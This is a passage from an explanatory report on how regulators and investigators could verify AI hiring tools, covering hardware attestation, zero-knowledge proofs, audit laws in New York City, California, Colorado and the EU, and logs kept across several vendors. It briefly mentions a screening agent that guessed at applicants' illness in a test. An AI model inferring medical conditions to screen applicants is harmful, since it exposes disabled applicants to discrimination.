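These tests don't verify compliance if the company then runs a different system, which can happen without bad intent. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that vendors retrain models and adjust thresholds continuously, may not keep old versions, and often push updates without checking how they affect fairness. They recommend logging which version and settings were active for each screening decision.

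Hardware attestation can make such a log credible to an outsider. The auditor first records a fingerprint of the tested model, its instructions and the program that controls its tools. When the company starts the system, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The outsider checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.

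The overhead of attestation is low enough for daily use. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Marcin Chrapek and colleagues, 2025) reports that running language models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips reduced throughput by 4 to 8 percent. On Intel processors, the loss was under 10 percent for Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Attestation relies on the chip's signing key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost under $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, and forged attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server. A company under investigation would have that access if it owned the server, so the system should run on hardware that someone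 else controls.

To use zero-knowledge proofs, the vendor first publishes a commitment to its model, which works like a fingerprint of the weights. For each decision, the vendor can then prove mathematically that this model produced this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof without trusting a chip or seeing the weights, and the input can stay secret too.

These proofs are still slow to generate for language models. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model took just under 15 minutes. In *zkGPT* (2025), Wenjie Qu and colleagues proved a run of GPT-2, a model about a hundredth of that size, in less than 25 seconds. That was roughly 185 and 279 times faster than two systems from 2024, so proving times may well have fallen further since. But both models are far smaller than the commercial ones an employer would probably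 rent.

At 15 minutes per call, proving ten calls for each of 1,000 applicants would take about 104 days on one machine. The company could instead commit to the model and all the inputs when it makes each decision, and produce proofs only for applicants who complain and for a random sample. Proofs for ten applicants would take 25 hours.

Unlike an ordinary log, a proof of this kind can also establish that the applicant's medical record could not have affected the calculation of her score. To do this, it must show that the score came from a fixed model, fixed instructions, random numbers chosen in advance and her redacted file. The record could still have affected what went into the redacted file. The company could also score her five times and report the lowest result, so it must commit to a single run beforehand. Attestation supports the same argument if the attested program controls every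 input.

Neither method shows that the tested system is any good. The screening agent guessed at illness in the test, so a perfect proof that it later ran as tested would also prove that it kept guessing in the same way.

### Audits and records that the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, the best-known audit law for hiring software, has been in force since July 2023. It forbids employers to use certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes what the auditor must report. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The audit must give these ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't cover disability.

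This audit would almost certainly miss a broken medical barrier. Suppose 10 percent of the men and women in that example have a health condition, as do 10 percent of the men and women the tool would advance. If the tool reads the medical files early and rejects everyone with the condition, it advances 45 men and 36 women, and the impact ratio is still 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find by early November 2024. Problems included missing demographic data, unclear grouping of results and questionable test data. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether it covers their software. Some employers or auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

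Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law was weak for the first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in 32 published audits, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It also has a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a new data analysis division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Better enforcement would make the audits more accurate, but they would still measure the wrong thing for a medical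 barrier.

California's rules are more useful here because they preserve evidence about individual decisions. Lockinger and Matsuo list four-year record retention among the requirements that took effect in October 2025. They also say the rules mandate anti-bias testing "or similar proactive efforts", but the rule text only makes such testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. If the dispatcher company's records include times, an investigator could compare when the medical form arrived with when the company made its offer. But having to keep existing records for four years doesn't mean the company has to record every time an agent reads a file.

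Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that Colorado's new law will apply to decisions from January 1, 2027, unless a pending xAI lawsuit delays it. Employers will have to keep, for at least three years after a decision, the records reasonably needed to show compliance, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Only the attorney general can enforce that duty. The legislature dropped the earlier law's impact assessment requirement, though Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests the new liability rules may lead companies to do the assessments anyway. Because the law doesn't specify when in the decision process medical information may be reviewed, employers can show compliance without recording when an agent saw a medical file.

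The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring access logs. High-risk systems, which include hiring tools, must be able to log events automatically, and their providers and users must generally keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the amendments moved the date for employment systems to December 2, 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. The Act specifies log contents only for certain biometric systems. A hiring tool's logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system works, so a log that left out who read the medical file, and when, might satisfy the Act.

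None of the four would reliably expose a broken sequence. California's records could if the employer happened to keep the relevant times, and the EU's logs could from late 2027 if the provider chose to record the relevant events. The most useful evidence may still be a dated form with a health question on it, or a withdrawal after every non-medical step was complete.

### Several vendors, several partial records

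The dispatcher company probably didn't build its own pipeline. One vendor might supply the screening agent, which runs on another company's model, while a benefits firm handles medical forms and a recruiting platform sends the offers. Suppose the benefits firm receives the applicant's questionnaire at 10:02, the screening vendor ranks her at 10:05, and the platform sends her offer at 10:30. Each firm's log is correct and shows nothing unusual. Someone can detect the violation only by combining the three logs, which requires accurate clocks and a shared application number.

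Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that components of hiring software that each pass their own tests can discriminate in combination, and that often no one can see the whole system. When someone does find a problem, the employer may be legally responsible for fixing it while only the vendor is technically able to. They argue that New York City's law makes this worse by putting every duty on the employer and letting vendors cite trade secrets to decline to take part in audits.

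Other jurisdictions have started to hold vendors responsible. California can treat a vendor as the employer's agent. Goodwin explains that in Colorado, developers and employers can't use a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports that in June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

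Liability doesn't guarantee that the evidence will be kept, however. Colorado employers must keep records for three years after a decision, while developers must keep theirs for three years after creating them, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. If a developer documents a model in January 2027 and an employer uses it to reject someone in June 2029, the developer may delete its documentation in January 2030, but the employer has to keep its records until June 2032. An investigator in 2031 could then find out what the model decided but perhaps not which model it was.

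An employer can prevent much of this through its vendor contracts. Lockinger and Matsuo recommend terms that give the employer audit rights and oblige vendors to cooperate. For a staged barrier, the contracts should also require every vendor to log each application under the same number, record the time of each read and each offer, and keep those logs for as long as the employer must keep its own.
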